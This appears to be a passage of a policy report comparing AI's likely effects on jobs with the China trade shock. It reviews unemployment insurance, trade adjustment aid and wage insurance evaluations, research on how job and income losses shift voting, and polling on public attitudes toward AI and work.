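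The evidence on places is more comforting because AI exposure is less concentrated. The ten local labor markets most exposed to Chinese imports had 5.8 times the average exposure, while the ten most exposed to AI have only 1.2 times the average. A region can absorb scattered layoffs more easily than the closure of its main factory, and the Federal Reserve can do more about a national slump than a local one. *The China shock hollowed out factory towns*, from Tufts University's Digital Planet research group, identifies white-collar cities as the places most at risk from AI. Even if it's right, those cities start with more educated workforces, which usually helps places recover.

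Trade with China benefited people across the country, largely through lower prices, while the job losses were concentrated in factory towns. AEI's *The China Shock, Revisited (Again)* (2025) describes this as a national gain alongside local pain. Countries that exported a lot to China, such as Germany and Switzerland, lost fewer factory jobs than the United States and Britain, which exported less.

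AI's gains and losses are more likely than those from Chinese imports to arise in the same cities, because those cities have both the companies that build AI and many of the office workers it could replace. That should help local tax revenue and create demand for other work. It may do little for the people who lose their jobs, though, because factory workers in places that recovered from import competition still didn't get their earnings back. The Stimson Center is concerned that the gains will go mainly to owners of capital, in which case living in the same city wouldn't help displaced workers much.

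Chinese competition eliminated jobs largely through factory closures. The earnings records can't show whether workers who kept their jobs also worked fewer hours, and the Economic Innovation Group's comparison doesn't address hours either. The China shock is therefore a reasonable guide to the effects of AI permanently eliminating jobs, but a poor one to the effects of software that changes a cashier's shifts every week.

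Brookings considers the evidence on AI's current effects inconclusive and claims of harm to particular groups premature. But if early signs in payroll data hold up, young people have so far been missing out on jobs in AI-exposed offices. That is almost the reverse of the pattern in factory towns, where older workers lost out and young people filled the new jobs. The 2014 study began with people who already had steady jobs, so it can't measure the effects of never getting a first one.

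## Unemployment insurance, wage insurance and trade adjustment aid

When American factory workers lost their jobs to Chinese imports, government benefits replaced only a small part of their lost pay. The United States has several programs for people who lose jobs, including one specifically for workers hurt by trade. Almost none of them help workers who keep their jobs but lose hours.

### Unemployment insurance

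Unemployment insurance temporarily replaces part of the wages of people who lose a job through no fault of their own. States run it within a federal framework and fund it mainly through payroll taxes on employers. To qualify, workers must have earned enough over about 12 months and must be looking for work. The rules vary widely by state, according to Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*. Most states pay for up to 26 weeks, but Florida, Kentucky and North Carolina stop at 12. Florida and Arizona replace less than 15 percent of average weekly wages.

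These rules exclude many people with the least steady pay. The lowest-paid workers often go months without pay, so some won't have earned enough to qualify. People who quit usually can't claim benefits either, and hourly workers who leave volatile jobs mostly do so by quitting. Most self-employed people get nothing because no employer pays payroll tax for them. There were about 16.5 million self-employed people in 2025, according to Equitable Growth's *What happens to U.S. workers without access to Unemployment Insurance*. People looking for a first job don't qualify, although the clearest change in AI-exposed jobs so far is that firms hire fewer young workers.

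Equitable Growth cites a 2022 government finding that almost 75 percent of potentially eligible unemployed people had not applied for unemployment insurance, and blames confusing rules and complicated applications.

Equitable Growth cites California records from 2000 to 2020 that give little support to the usual objection that higher benefits discourage people from going back to work. It also reports that workers in North Carolina ended up in worse-matched, lower-paid jobs after the state cut benefits in 2013. This is decent evidence that current benefits do little harm to employment, but weaker evidence about much larger ones.

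### Lost hours without a layoff

Two parts of the unemployment system pay people who still have a job. The more common is the partial benefit. Above a small earnings allowance, states typically cut the weekly payment by a dollar for each dollar earned, so part-time work adds little to income. Most states stop paying once a week's wages reach the full weekly benefit or slightly more. Laid-off workers who drive for Uber can lose benefits this way too.

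Under short-time compensation, also called work sharing, an employer that would otherwise lay off a fifth of its staff can cut everyone's hours by a fifth, and each worker then collects a fifth of a weekly unemployment benefit. Federal law limits the cut to between 10 and 60 percent of normal hours. Only some states run a program, and workers can't apply on their own because the employer has to submit a plan.

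Germany's work-sharing program, Kurzarbeit, is the best known. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* (2026) credits it with helping Germany become the only G7 country to avoid rising unemployment in the 2008 financial crisis. Work sharing suits a temporary slump because the firm will need its staff again. If AI has permanently taken over their work, work sharing mostly delays layoffs.

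### The pandemic program for gig workers

In March 2020 Congress extended unemployment benefits, until September 2021, to self-employed people, contractors and gig workers who had lost work because of the pandemic. Equitable Growth reports that the share of unemployed people receiving benefits rose to as much as 88 percent with this expansion, but the share was 90 percent in California and 25 percent in Florida. Florida's short benefit period seems to explain much of the gap, since more than 20 percent of its claimants ran out of benefits in 2020, compared with 6 percent nationally.

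Governments can therefore pay gig workers when they want to, but the program covered an obvious loss of work at a time when claimants had to prove little about its cause. A driver whose weekly earnings went from $900 to $600 and back in an ordinary year would be much harder to insure, because drivers choose some of their own hours.

### Trade Adjustment Assistance

Trade Adjustment Assistance began in 1962 and took its last new applicants in 2022, when Congress let it lapse. Its backers wanted to help workers and reduce opposition to freer trade. It covered training costs and extended unemployment payments as long as the worker stayed in training, for up to three years in its later form. Workers or their representatives had to petition the Labor Department, where an investigator decided whether foreign competition had caused the layoffs at their plant.

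Evaluations of the training disagree sharply. The Labor Department's official study, *Estimated Impacts for Participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program* (Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues, 2012), compared participants with similar unemployed workers outside the program. After four years, participants had almost caught up in employment and earnings, but they had lost so much working time in training that the estimated net cost to society was $53,802 per participant.

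*Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (Hyman 2018) uses a better comparison, between workers whose petitions went to lenient and strict investigators. Some investigators approved many more petitions than others from the same industry, and plants were assigned to investigators almost at random. Suppose a lenient investigator approves 80 percent of petitions and a strict one approves 60 percent. If workers assigned to the lenient one earn an average of $10,000 more over ten years, the extra 20 percentage points of approvals must account for the whole difference, so approval raises a worker's ten-year earnings by an average of $10,000 ÷ 0.20, or $50,000.

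Hyman found about the same, using 20 years of worker records. *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (Leibenluft, 2026) reports that retrained workers earned about $50,000 more over ten years, but gave up roughly $10,000 during the training. The gains faded over time only in states where training was short. Hyman's result deserves more weight than the official study's because luck decided who got help, and because the official study stopped after four years and covered the Great Recession. But Hyman's result applies to borderline cases, where investigators could disagree, and may not hold for plants that every investigator would have approved or rejected.

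The bigger failure of Trade Adjustment Assistance was that it reached few workers. The China shock destroyed as many as 2 million jobs, but from 2004 to 2006 the program covered only about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year entered training.

### Wage insurance

From 2009, workers aged 50 or older who qualified for trade aid could choose wage insurance instead of training. If their new job paid less than the old one and no more than $50,000 a year, the government paid half the difference for up to two years, to a maximum of $10,000.

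The best evidence on it comes from Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, who followed 76,500 workers laid off from about 1,000 firms. They compared people who were just over 50 when they lost their jobs with people who were just under. The two groups should be nearly identical apart from access to wage insurance, except that disability benefits also become easier to get at 50, which lowers employment. To remove that effect, the researchers used workers whose petitions the Labor Department had denied:

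effect of wage insurance = (jump at age 50 among approved workers) − (jump at age 50 among denied workers)

Liberty Street Economics' *Wage Insurance* (2024), a summary by the same researchers, reports that two years after the layoff, the share of approved workers with a job was 8.8 percentage points higher among those just over age 50 than among those just under. If the share among denied workers had been, say, 4 points lower for those just over 50, the estimated effect would be 12.8 points.

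The estimates ranged from 8 to 17 points over the first two years and faded to zero by the fourth. Without wage insurance, the average worker spent about 18 months out of work after the layoff, and eligibility cut that by about three months. Over four years, eligible workers earned about $18,000 more, not counting the subsidy, than the $68,630 they would otherwise have earned. Their new jobs seemed no worse by any measure in the study. Some supporters had hoped that wage insurance would help workers move to new industries, but eligible workers were no more likely to do so.

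The program also appears to have paid for itself. Hyman and colleagues estimate that it cost about $3,100 per eligible worker, including administration, and returned about $10,800 to the government through extra taxes and lower unemployment payments.

These effects are surprisingly large for such a small payment. The researchers' model of job search predicts that wage insurance would shorten time out of work by about half a quarter, compared with the full quarter they measured. The difference is within the margin of error, but it suggests the true effect may be smaller. Their main sample was also limited to layoffs where they expected many workers to use the program. When they changed this restriction, the estimated earnings gain ranged from about $12,000 to $22,000.

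Earlier trials elsewhere were less encouraging. Canada offered a random sample of laid-off workers 75 percent of the gap between their old and new wages for two years, with modest results. But to qualify, workers had to find full-time work within 26 weeks, and in the American study more than 40 percent of eligible workers who found jobs took longer than that.

### What one worker would get

The first section described a worker whose monthly pay alternates between $5,200 and $2,800. The table shows what each program would pay this worker in a low month and after a layoff. It assumes a weekly unemployment benefit of half the worker's average weekly pay, or $462, which is more than some states allow.

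| Program | Low month, same job | After a layoff |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment insurance | $0 | $2,000 a month, for up to 26 weeks in most states |
| Short-time compensation | About $710, if the employer has an approved plan | $0 |
| Trade Adjustment Assistance (closed to new applicants) | $0 | $2,000 a month during training, once unemployment insurance runs out, if imports caused the layoff |
| Wage insurance (closed to new applicants) | $0 | $600 a month if the worker is 50 or older, imports caused the layoff and the new job pays $2,800 a month |

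In a low month this worker earns $2,800, or about $646 a week if the employer spreads the 112 hours evenly, which is too much for a partial benefit. Unemployment insurance works by the week, so the result depends on the schedule. If the worker instead had 48 hours a week for two and a third weeks, then two weeks with no work, they could claim $923 for the two empty weeks. Most states don't pay for the first week of a claim, which would halve that amount.

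The $710 from short-time compensation is based on a normal week of 40 hours, which makes 26 hours a 35 percent cut. That amount would more than cover the $400 gap between this worker's bills and pay in a low month. But the employer has to certify that shorter hours are replacing layoffs, and a shop that regularly swings between overtime and slack weeks probably couldn't.

Trade aid covered workers who lost hours to imports, but its extended payments started only after unemployment benefits ran out, and this worker would never have received any. Wage insurance required losing the old job. The demoted worker in the first section, whose pay fell from $4,000 to $2,800 a month with the same employer, would have received nothing from it. Someone of the same age who took the same pay cut by changing jobs after a layoff could have collected $10,000 over 17 months.

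Wage insurance is also a poor fit for people whose new jobs have unsteady hours. Recipients had to work full time, or at least 20 hours a week while in training (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021, *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories*). A job that drops to 26 hours a week in slack months might not qualify.

Until the end of July 2020, anyone on unemployment benefits got an extra $600 a week. Under the pandemic program, a freelancer with the same average income of $4,000 a month would have received about $4,600 a month while out of work. One who still earned $646 a week would have received nothing, because the $600 went only to people who qualified for some regular benefit.

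### Longer benefits, and for more people

Most proposals for addressing AI's effects on workers would extend these programs. In October 2026 Senator Ron Wyden introduced a bill to set federal minimum standards for unemployment benefits and cover more kinds of workers. Benefits would last up to 52 weeks when unemployment reached 8.5 percent (Blake 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*). Equitable Growth discusses a jobseeker's allowance, a modest weekly payment for people who don't qualify for ordinary benefits, including the self-employed and people looking for a first job.

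Hertel-Fernandez (2026) proposes in *Solidarity Insurance for AI* that unions run unemployment benefits and retraining. This might help with low take-up, since unions filed many of the petitions for trade adjustment aid and helped workers use it.

Anthropic also ties its proposals to the unemployment rate, according to Windfall Trust's *The AI labs measure how AI impacts work and suggest solutions*. With unemployment around 5 percent, the company suggests investment accounts and wage insurance. At about 10 percent, it would add longer unemployment benefits, and if unemployment rose above historical peaks, it would add payments closer to a universal basic income.

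Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says people may keep their jobs while their pay and security get worse, so it recommends that governments also track wages and underemployment. A policy trigger based on unemployment would miss these losses. Windfall Trust raises a similar concern about young people who never get hired and may stop looking for work.

Several bills would make the AI industry pay for programs to help workers. Senator Mark Kelly's would set up an AI Horizon Fund for job training and a stronger safety net, according to supporters quoted in *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (Office of Senator Mark Kelly, 2026). *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar's bill would tax AI tokens, the chunks of text that models process, and spend the money on jobs in housing, infrastructure,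 child care and elder care if AI causes mass unemployment. Congress tried something similar in 1974, when it created a trust fund for trade aid that was supposed to grow with imports, but the government never put it into effect.

### Proving that AI caused a loss

A program limited to AI layoffs would need to decide which layoffs count. Trade aid is a discouraging precedent. For at least the program's first six years, the government approved none of the 26 petitions it received. It approved 81 percent in 1980 and less than 15 percent in each of the next two years, after the Reagan administration took a harder line. Even successful applicants often waited months or years for help. Hyman's study was possible only because approval depended partly on who read the petition, which is a strong argument against this kind of test.

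AI would be harder to identify than trade as the cause of a job loss. Imports leave customs records, while the main evidence that AI replaced someone is often the employer's own account. In November 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced a bill to make large companies report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for better data on displacement, Fortune reported. Reporting could help researchers, but a company might blame AI to impress investors, or hide its role to avoid a tax or bad publicity. Layoff reports would also miss workers whose hours are cut and graduates who are never hired.

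The Century Foundation, a think tank, proposed extending trade aid to workers who lose jobs to technology, using a Labor Department list of affected occupations. A list would be faster than investigating each layoff, but an accountant in a listed occupation could qualify after losing a job for other reasons. Leibenluft accepts this because he thinks officials who ran trade aid spent too much effort excluding ineligible workers. He would rather raise benefits for everyone who loses a job, partly because he thinks it would be perverse to give a well-paid worker replaced by AI much more than a low-wage worker laid off for another reason. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* also favors helping people who lose a job for any reason.

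Leibenluft has the better argument, but his approach would cost more. Trade adjustment aid spent $9.2 billion on about 341,000 workers between 2009 and 2022, or roughly $27,000 each. At that rate, helping a million people a year would cost about $27 billion annually, about three times what the program spent over that whole period.

### Extending wage insurance

The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, recommends piloting wage insurance now because it would be useful across a range of forecasts about AI. The old rules would have to change first. An analyst whose salary fell from $96,000 to $72,000 would have received nothing at any age, because the new salary is above the $50,000 limit. The young workers who have lost the most ground in exposed jobs are also decades below the minimum age. It is unknown whether the results would carry over to people in their twenties or thirties.

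A national program could also lower wages. Fewer than 0.3 percent of people filing new unemployment claims were eligible for the old program, so employers had no reason to adjust their offers. If most applicants had wage insurance, an employer could cut an offer by $1,000 and the applicant would lose only $500. Liberty Street Economics acknowledges that this would reduce the gains for workers. Lower offers would also weaken the finding that the program pays for itself.

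Parsons (2023), in *How should job displacement wage losses be insured?*, points to potential problems with insuring the wages a worker actually loses and notes that many countries require severance pay instead. A fixed severance payment doesn't reward anyone for accepting a worse-paid job, but someone who finds equally good work within a week gets as much as someone whose pay permanently falls by half.

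### Portable benefits, cash and savings

Benefits that workers can get without losing a job would do more for people with uneven pay. One example is portable benefits, which are accounts that stay with workers as they move between employers or apps. Senator Bill Cassidy proposed a bill in 2025 that would let companies contribute to benefits for contractors without the contributions counting as evidence that the contractors are employees. The contributions would have to be large to help much. If a platform contributed 4 percent of earnings, a driver making $200 a week would get $8 a week and need almost a year to save $400.

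Regular cash payments would help immediately. With an extra $400 a month, the worker with alternating pay could cover all the bills in a low month. Income would still swing by $2,400, but the symmetric change would fall from 60 to 55 percent because average income would be higher. Nobody would have to prove why their hours changed, and earning more wouldn't reduce the payment. The main objection is the cost, about $1.3 trillion a year for some 270 million American adults. Amodei, who supports something like a basic income if AI permanently reduces the demand for labor, suggested paying for it with taxes on "relevant companies" or higher capital gains taxes. Some recipients would also work less, but that may be part of the benefit for a parent who takes extra night shifts to cover low months.

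Other proposals would increase household assets. *Addressing AI-Induced Labor Market Risks Through Enhanced Individual Capital Income* (Greenberg Gelbwaser, Kaplan and Lichtinger, 2025) proposes that governments encourage saving, especially among people with little access to welfare, such as the self-employed in some countries. Where households already have substantial savings, it would let them withdraw perhaps a third early, but only after the government announces a major, prolonged rise in unemployment. The accounts Anthropic proposes would hold shares in AI companies, and exposed workers could draw on them while changing careers. Windfall Trust notes that Anthropic has not promised any of its own shares.

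AI shares might rise in value as AI takes people's jobs, which would make them a partial hedge. But someone whose pay falls from $48,000 to $33,600 for ten years loses $144,000, and a $5,000 account would have to grow almost 29-fold to replace it. Savings are much better at covering short gaps. The Federal Reserve's 2025 survey found that 37 percent of adults couldn't cover a $400 expense with cash or its equivalent. The worker with alternating pay is short by the same amount in a low month, but couldn't withdraw the money under either proposal, because that worker hasn't changed careers and unemployment hasn't risen.

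## How people vote after income shocks

Congress created trade adjustment aid partly to keep workers from turning against free trade, on the assumption that people who lose income punish politicians for it. Studies that compare places hurt more by imports or robots with places that largely escaped mostly find that the harder-hit places shifted to the right. Studies that follow individuals before and after a loss mostly find little or no effect on their votes.

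### Imports and American elections

In *Importing Political Polarization?* (2020), Autor, Dorn and colleagues measured how much Chinese imports had grown in each area's industries and compared election results between 2000 and 2016. They used the same kind of instrumental variable as in their study of factory workers' earnings.

From 2010 on, areas with more exposure were more likely to elect Republicans to the House of Representatives. The gains went to the party's conservative half, which the researchers identified from each candidate's donors. Between 2002 and 2016, the chance of electing a conservative Republican rose about 13 percentage points more in a district at the 75th percentile of exposure than in one at the 25th. Moderate Democrats had the largest losses.

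The 13-point estimate is only borderline significant. It also overstates how many people changed their minds, because imports barely changed the Republican share of the House vote. The party won more close races and fewer landslides. Suppose Republicans get 48 percent in one district and 62 percent in another. If those shares move to 51 and 59 percent, the average is still 55 percent, but the party holds two seats instead of one.

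Presidential elections allow a clearer comparison because every county chooses between the same candidates. From 2000 to 2016, moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of exposure to Chinese imports raised the Republican vote share by about 1 percentage point. The researchers calculated in a separate note that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and therefore the 2016 election, if Chinese imports had grown half as much. But those states were so close that many other things could also have decided them.

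Import competition helped conservative Republicans in counties with a non-Hispanic White majority. In other counties, it raised the chance of electing a liberal Democrat by about 21 percentage points, almost entirely at the expense of moderate Democrats. Autor and colleagues warn that splitting the data this way raises the risk of false positives. Another team studied presidential elections from 1992 to 2008 and found that trade with China seemed to hurt Republican candidates. Autor and colleagues reply that those results cover an earlier period and mix elections with and without a sitting president on the ballot.

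### Brexit, robots and the radical right

Britain's 2016 vote to leave the European Union followed a similar pattern. *Global Competition and Brexit* (Colantone and Stanig, 2016) found that the Leave share was 2 points higher in regions where the import shock was one standard deviation larger, roughly the gap between an average region and one in the top sixth. Leave won with 51.9 percent of the vote. If the regional estimate held nationwide, a shock one standard deviation smaller everywhere would have cut that to 49.9 percent, though comparing regions can't really establish what would have happened to the whole country.

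In Colantone and Stanig's analysis of individual voters, service workers, whose jobs Chinese imports don't directly threaten, responded to the import shock in their region about as much as anyone else. Retired people were the exception. Colantone and Stanig (2018) concluded that people reacted to the state of their region regardless of their own situation. Political scientists call this sociotropic voting, as opposed to pocketbook voting, in which people respond to their own finances.

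*The Trade Origins of Economic Nationalism* (Colantone and Stanig, 2018) found that, across 15 Western European countries, regions where Chinese imports grew more between 1988 and 2007 gave more support to nationalist and radical-right parties.

Industrial robots are a closer parallel to AI than imports are, because the employer can stay in business and need fewer people. A person's current job can hide their exposure to robots, since a welder who lost his job to one ten years ago may now drive a van. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, therefore estimated which jobs each person would probably have held before automation. They measured exposure by combining how easily machines could do those jobs with the pace of robot adoption in the person's country.

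In *We Were The Robots*, a working paper on 14 countries, Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2019) found that people with more exposure to robots were more likely to support the radical right. These people also tended to be gloomier about the economy, less satisfied with the government and less confident that they could influence politics.

### Economics or culture?

Some researchers think votes like these are a reaction against multiculturalism and liberal social values and have little to do with income. Brexit seems to support this view, since Leave voters often gave immigration as their reason.

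When Colantone and Stanig put both explanations into one statistical model, worry about immigration strongly predicted a Leave vote, and the import shock predicted very little. This comparison may understate the economic explanation relative to the cultural one, because they also found that the import shock itself worsened attitudes toward immigration. Those attitudes had no clear relation to how many immigrants lived in a region. If imports change votes by changing attitudes, a model that holds attitudes constant leaves out that effect.

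Immigration may still have had some effect of its own. In the published article, Leave did better in regions with more immigrants from the countries that had recently joined the EU.

In the 2021 robot study, exposure to robots was still linked to support for the radical right after controls for hostility to immigrants, fear of losing status, traditional values and globalization. Exposure also interacted with these other causes. *The Surge of Economic Nationalism in Western Europe* (Colantone and Stanig, 2019) treats the cultural explanation as partly a rival to its own and partly a complement.

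Autor and colleagues cite economic models in which losing income strengthens people's identification with a nation or an ethnic group, and politicians then exploit the division. They can't separate this from a simpler explanation, that groups compete harder for public money when there is less of it. Neither fully explains why so much of the reaction went to the right. Stanig suspects that the decline of labor unions is part of the answer, according to PsyPost's *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*, but his team was still collecting data to test this.

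### Did trade aid soften the reaction?

In interpreting their results, Colantone and Stanig blame the Brexit vote on governments that let trade displace workers without compensating them, but they say they are partly agnostic about how imports led to Leave votes. American trade adjustment aid allows a more direct test, because some places received much more of it than others.

Trade Adjustment Assistance is federal aid for US workers who lose their jobs to foreign trade. Ritchie and You's *Trump and Trade* (2021) finds that Donald Trump had less support in 2016 in places that had received more of this aid. Kim and Pelc's *The Politics of Trade Adjustment Versus Trade Protection* (2021) finds that places that had benefited from it later sought less protection from imports.

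Both results fit what the program's founders hoped for. The main difficulty is that unions filed many of the petitions for aid, and places with strong unions may have resisted Trump even without it. The best way around this problem is to compare petitions that happened to get lenient investigators with those that got strict ones, as Hyman did to measure the effect on earnings. Even if the aid softened the political reaction, it reached too few people to change the national vote much.

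Governments should find it easier to fund compensation for losses caused by robots than for losses caused by imports. Colantone, quoted by Bocconi University, points out that firms adopting robots tend to be successful, so they generate money that governments could redistribute, whereas imports wiped out whole industrial districts. The same would apply to AI if governments chose to tax the gains.

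### After a job loss

Upward and Wright (2024), in *Income shocks, political support and voting behaviour*, examined whether the people who lost income are the ones who changed their votes, which comparisons between places can't show. They used two linked British surveys that interviewed the same people about once a year between 1991 and 2021. They compared people who had lost a job through redundancy or dismissal with people who hadn't, and weighted the comparison group to match the job losers' earlier work, education and political support.

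| Support for | Average share | Up to 1 year after job loss | 1–3 years | 3–6 years | Over 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The governing party | 32% | −2.1 | −2.9 | −2.8 | −3.1 (borderline) |
| A left-wing party | 39% | +0.4 | −1.4 (borderline) | −1.2 | −0.4 |
| No party | 24% | +0.1 | +2.4 | +1.1 | +0.4 |
| A fringe party (England only) | 6% | +1.0 | +0.4 | −0.9 | −0.9 |

Losing a job reduced support for the governing party by about 3 percentage points, from about 32% to 29%. It also temporarily raised the share of people with no party. Only these two effects are clearly different from zero. Reported votes in general elections showed a similar pattern, with more uncertainty.

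Losing a job had no significant effect on hostility to the European Union. People who lost their jobs were more hostile to it than other people, but the gap existed before they lost their jobs, and it mostly disappeared once Upward and Wright compared them with similar people.

Losing a job seems to have mattered more than losing income. People whose pay fell by more than 42 percent reacted about as much as job losers in general. When a partner lost a job, household income dropped sharply, but the other partner's support for the government didn't fall. Upward and Wright suggest that lost status or self-esteem may explain this better than lost income. However, the estimates for partners are less precise, so the study could have missed a small effect.

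The evidence is less clear on whether people have to blame the government before they turn against it. Upward and Wright cite one study of British voters which found that personal finances matter only when people hold government policy responsible. They also cite one which found that the death of a spouse reduces support for the governing party, although nobody could reasonably blame the government for that. They tested the question themselves by excluding job losses during the 2008–2009 recession, when blame should have been strongest. Their results barely changed, but only 102 of their 2,481 job losses happened then, so the test had little chance of showing a difference.

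Views on policy may respond more than party support. Margalit's *Explaining Social Policy Preferences* (2013) followed a national sample of Americans from 2007 to 2011, through the financial crisis. People who suffered economic hardship, especially job loss, became much more supportive of welfare spending, and Republicans moved further than Democrats. The change faded as their employment improved. Such a shift would be hard to detect in British election results, because someone might want more generous benefits and still be fed up with a Labour government.

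O'Grady also studied social policy preferences and found that they stayed stable in Swiss panel data even as people's economic circumstances changed. This may be compatible with Margalit's finding. If views shift after a job loss and then drift back, a long panel will show mostly stability, especially in a country with low unemployment. Margalit's sample also lived through the worst American recession in decades, when unemployment was widely covered in the news.

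### An index of insecurity

Job loss is only one kind of income shock. Bossert, Clark and colleagues (2019), in *Economic Insecurity and the Rise of the Right*, built an index from the whole recent history of a person's income:

insecurity = loss weight × sum of past losses − gain weight × sum of past gains

Older losses and gains count for less. Suppose losses and gains are weighted equally and a change counts for 10 percent less each year. A household whose income has stayed at $48,000 a year scores zero. If its income instead fell by $8,000 two years ago and recovered last year, its score is 0.9 × 8,000 for the loss minus 8,000 for the gain, or −800. If its income rose by $8,000 two years ago and fell back last year, its score is +800.

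These two households had equally volatile incomes, but the index rates one as more secure than the steady household and the other as less secure, because Bossert and colleagues assume that a recovery builds confidence and a recent loss undermines it. The index therefore measures something quite different from volatility. The worker whose pay alternates between $5,200 and $2,800 a month would score zero, because the index uses yearly income. The demoted worker, whose yearly income fell from $48,000 to $40,800 and then $33,600, would score 13,680.

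According to the researchers' article for LSE, a one standard deviation rise in insecurity widened the gap between Conservative and Labour support in Britain by a little under 1.5 points from 1995 to 2008. In surveys from 2017 and 2018, the same rise was associated with a 1-point higher chance of favoring Leave. Greater insecurity was also associated with more support for Trump in the United States and for the main center-right parties in Germany.

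These results seem to conflict with those of Upward and Wright, who used the same British survey and found no move to the right. The most likely reason is that the two teams made different comparisons. Bossert and colleagues compared the politics of people who had the same age, income, education and job status but different income histories, while Upward and Wright looked at whether the same person's politics changed after a loss. People with declining incomes may have leaned toward Leave even before the decline, as people who later lost their jobs did before losing them.

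The party in power could also explain part of the gap. Labour governed Britain for most of 1995 to 2008, so voters who turned against the government would often have turned to the Conservatives. But Bossert and colleagues report that their results don't depend on which party was governing.

### Who stops voting

The two research groups that study insecurity disagree even more about turnout. Bossert and colleagues found that insecurity makes people more engaged, and that each standard deviation increase in insecurity went with a 0.68 percentage point higher chance of voting in the 2016 American election. Guiso, Herrera and colleagues (2024), in *Economic insecurity and the demand for populism in Europe*, found that insecure people are less likely to vote, and more likely to choose a populist party if they do.

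Guiso and colleagues analyzed European surveys from 2002 to 2018. They used temperature and rainfall on election day as instrumental variables to separate the decision to vote from the choice of party, since bad weather keeps some people at home without changing which party they prefer. They estimate that almost 40 percent of the rise in the populist vote share comes from lower turnout.

Suppose 800 of 1,000 people vote and 160 of them, or 20 percent, choose a populist party. After a shock, 765 vote and 172 choose the populists, or 22.5 percent. If turnout had stayed at 800, those 172 votes would have been 21.5 percent, so 1 of the 2.5 percentage points comes from lower turnout. A study that counted only populist votes would include the 12 extra votes but not the effect of turnout.

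The two indexes measure such different things that both teams may be right. Guiso and colleagues count people as insecure if they were recently unemployed, find it hard to live on their income or do manual work in a factory. These are mostly people with lasting disadvantages, who vote less anyway. Bossert and colleagues hold income and unemployment constant, which removes most of that difference.

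In *Income Changes Do Not Influence Political Participation*, Jungkunz and Marx (2021) used nine panel surveys from six countries to separate income differences between people from changes in one person's income. In the surveys that asked about voting, people in the top tenth of household incomes were usually 8 to 23 percentage points more likely to vote than those in the bottom tenth. But when one person moved from the bottom tenth to the top, their chance of voting changed by 1.2 points in Switzerland and by little or nothing elsewhere.

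Large drops in income, of at least two deciles, also had almost no effect on turnout. In Britain, they lowered the chance of voting in the same year by 1 percentage point. Results were similar for poorer people and for those with little interest in politics. The turnout gap between rich and poor seems to open in childhood. Among British 18-year-olds, about 75 percent of those from high-income homes intended to vote, compared with about 60 percent of the rest.

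Job loss may be an exception. Upward and Wright found that people were 3.4 points more likely not to vote one to three years after losing a job, but this increase had disappeared by the next period they measured.

### Why places move more than people

The regional effects are too large to come only from people who lost their jobs. Suppose 3 percent of a region's voters lose their jobs to imports, and each becomes 3 points less likely to support the government, as in the British panel. The region's vote would move by only 0.09 points, but Colantone and Stanig found a 2-point difference in the Brexit vote. Even if half of the people who lost their jobs switched to Leave, they would add only 1.5 points.

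So most of the effect must come from people who kept their jobs. They may have watched friends lose work, or seen house prices and public services decline. Hays, Lim and Spoon note that right-wing populism has more support in regions exposed to trade, but that people hurt by globalization are no more likely than others to support it. They argue that economic change alters beliefs across a whole region.

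The threat of losing a job may also affect votes differently from the loss itself. Upward and Wright cite a 2020 study by Thomas Kurer of routine workers, whose jobs were vulnerable to automation, in three European countries. Those who kept their jobs moved toward right-wing populist parties, while those who lost them moved toward the traditional left or stopped supporting any party. This would also explain why the robot studies find an effect among individuals, since they measure how vulnerable people's work is and so include many who never lost a job.

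This is probably the most important result in the literature for AI, because many office workers fear for their jobs but few have lost them. However, AI exposure is spread more evenly across the country than import competition was. Autor and colleagues suggest that import competition changed votes partly because the damage was concentrated in particular towns and among less-educated men, which made it easy to notice. Layoffs scattered across many cities may not produce the same reaction from neighbors.

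### Swings in pay without job loss

Hardly any of this research isolates people who keep a job while their pay goes up and down. Upward and Wright's comparison groups a cashier whose hours change every week with everyone else who didn't lose a job. Jungkunz and Marx come closest, since their income drops include many that didn't involve job loss, and they found almost no effect. But the panels collect data only about once a year, so they can't show how much pay changed from month to month.

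Upward and Wright also mention a 2015 study that combined unemployment, low pay, temporary work and involuntary part-time work into one measure of disadvantage. People whose position worsened became more supportive of redistribution. Involuntary part-time work is the closest of these to a cashier losing shifts, but the combined measure can't show how much it contributed to this change.

Unsteady pay could plausibly affect votes by lowering wellbeing. Unpredictable schedules are bad for sleep, and research that Upward and Wright cite suggests that unhappier people are less likely to support the governing party. But lower wellbeing can't fully explain Upward and Wright's own results, because job losers' wellbeing caught up with that of other workers within four years, while their support for the government stayed low for longer.

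Unsteady pay probably has a small effect on each person's vote, but it could add up. About 60 percent of American workers are paid hourly. If unsteady pay moved their vote by half a point, the vote among all workers would move by 0.3 points, more than three times the shift from job losses in the regional example. Upward and Wright's estimates have a margin of error of about 2 points, so a study of that size would miss an effect this small.

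A better test would follow hourly workers who move between steady and erratic employers, as Ganong and colleagues did, and link them to public American voter files. These files show whether someone voted but not for whom, so the study could settle the question of turnout but would need surveys to find out which party gained.

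## Public opinion and elections on AI and jobs

People who worry about AI and work could want at least four things from the government: rules on how companies build and use AI, income protection for people who lose pay, retraining, or a halt to building AI systems and the data centers that run them. They can want one without the others. For example, a truck driver might want a ban on driverless trucks but not want retraining.

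Polls often don't distinguish between these demands. In September 2026 the polling center AP-NORC surveyed 2,140 American adults, and 64 percent thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to protect workers (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). But protecting workers could mean any of the four demands, so a cashier whose hours change every week and an accountant who fears a layoff could both call it important.

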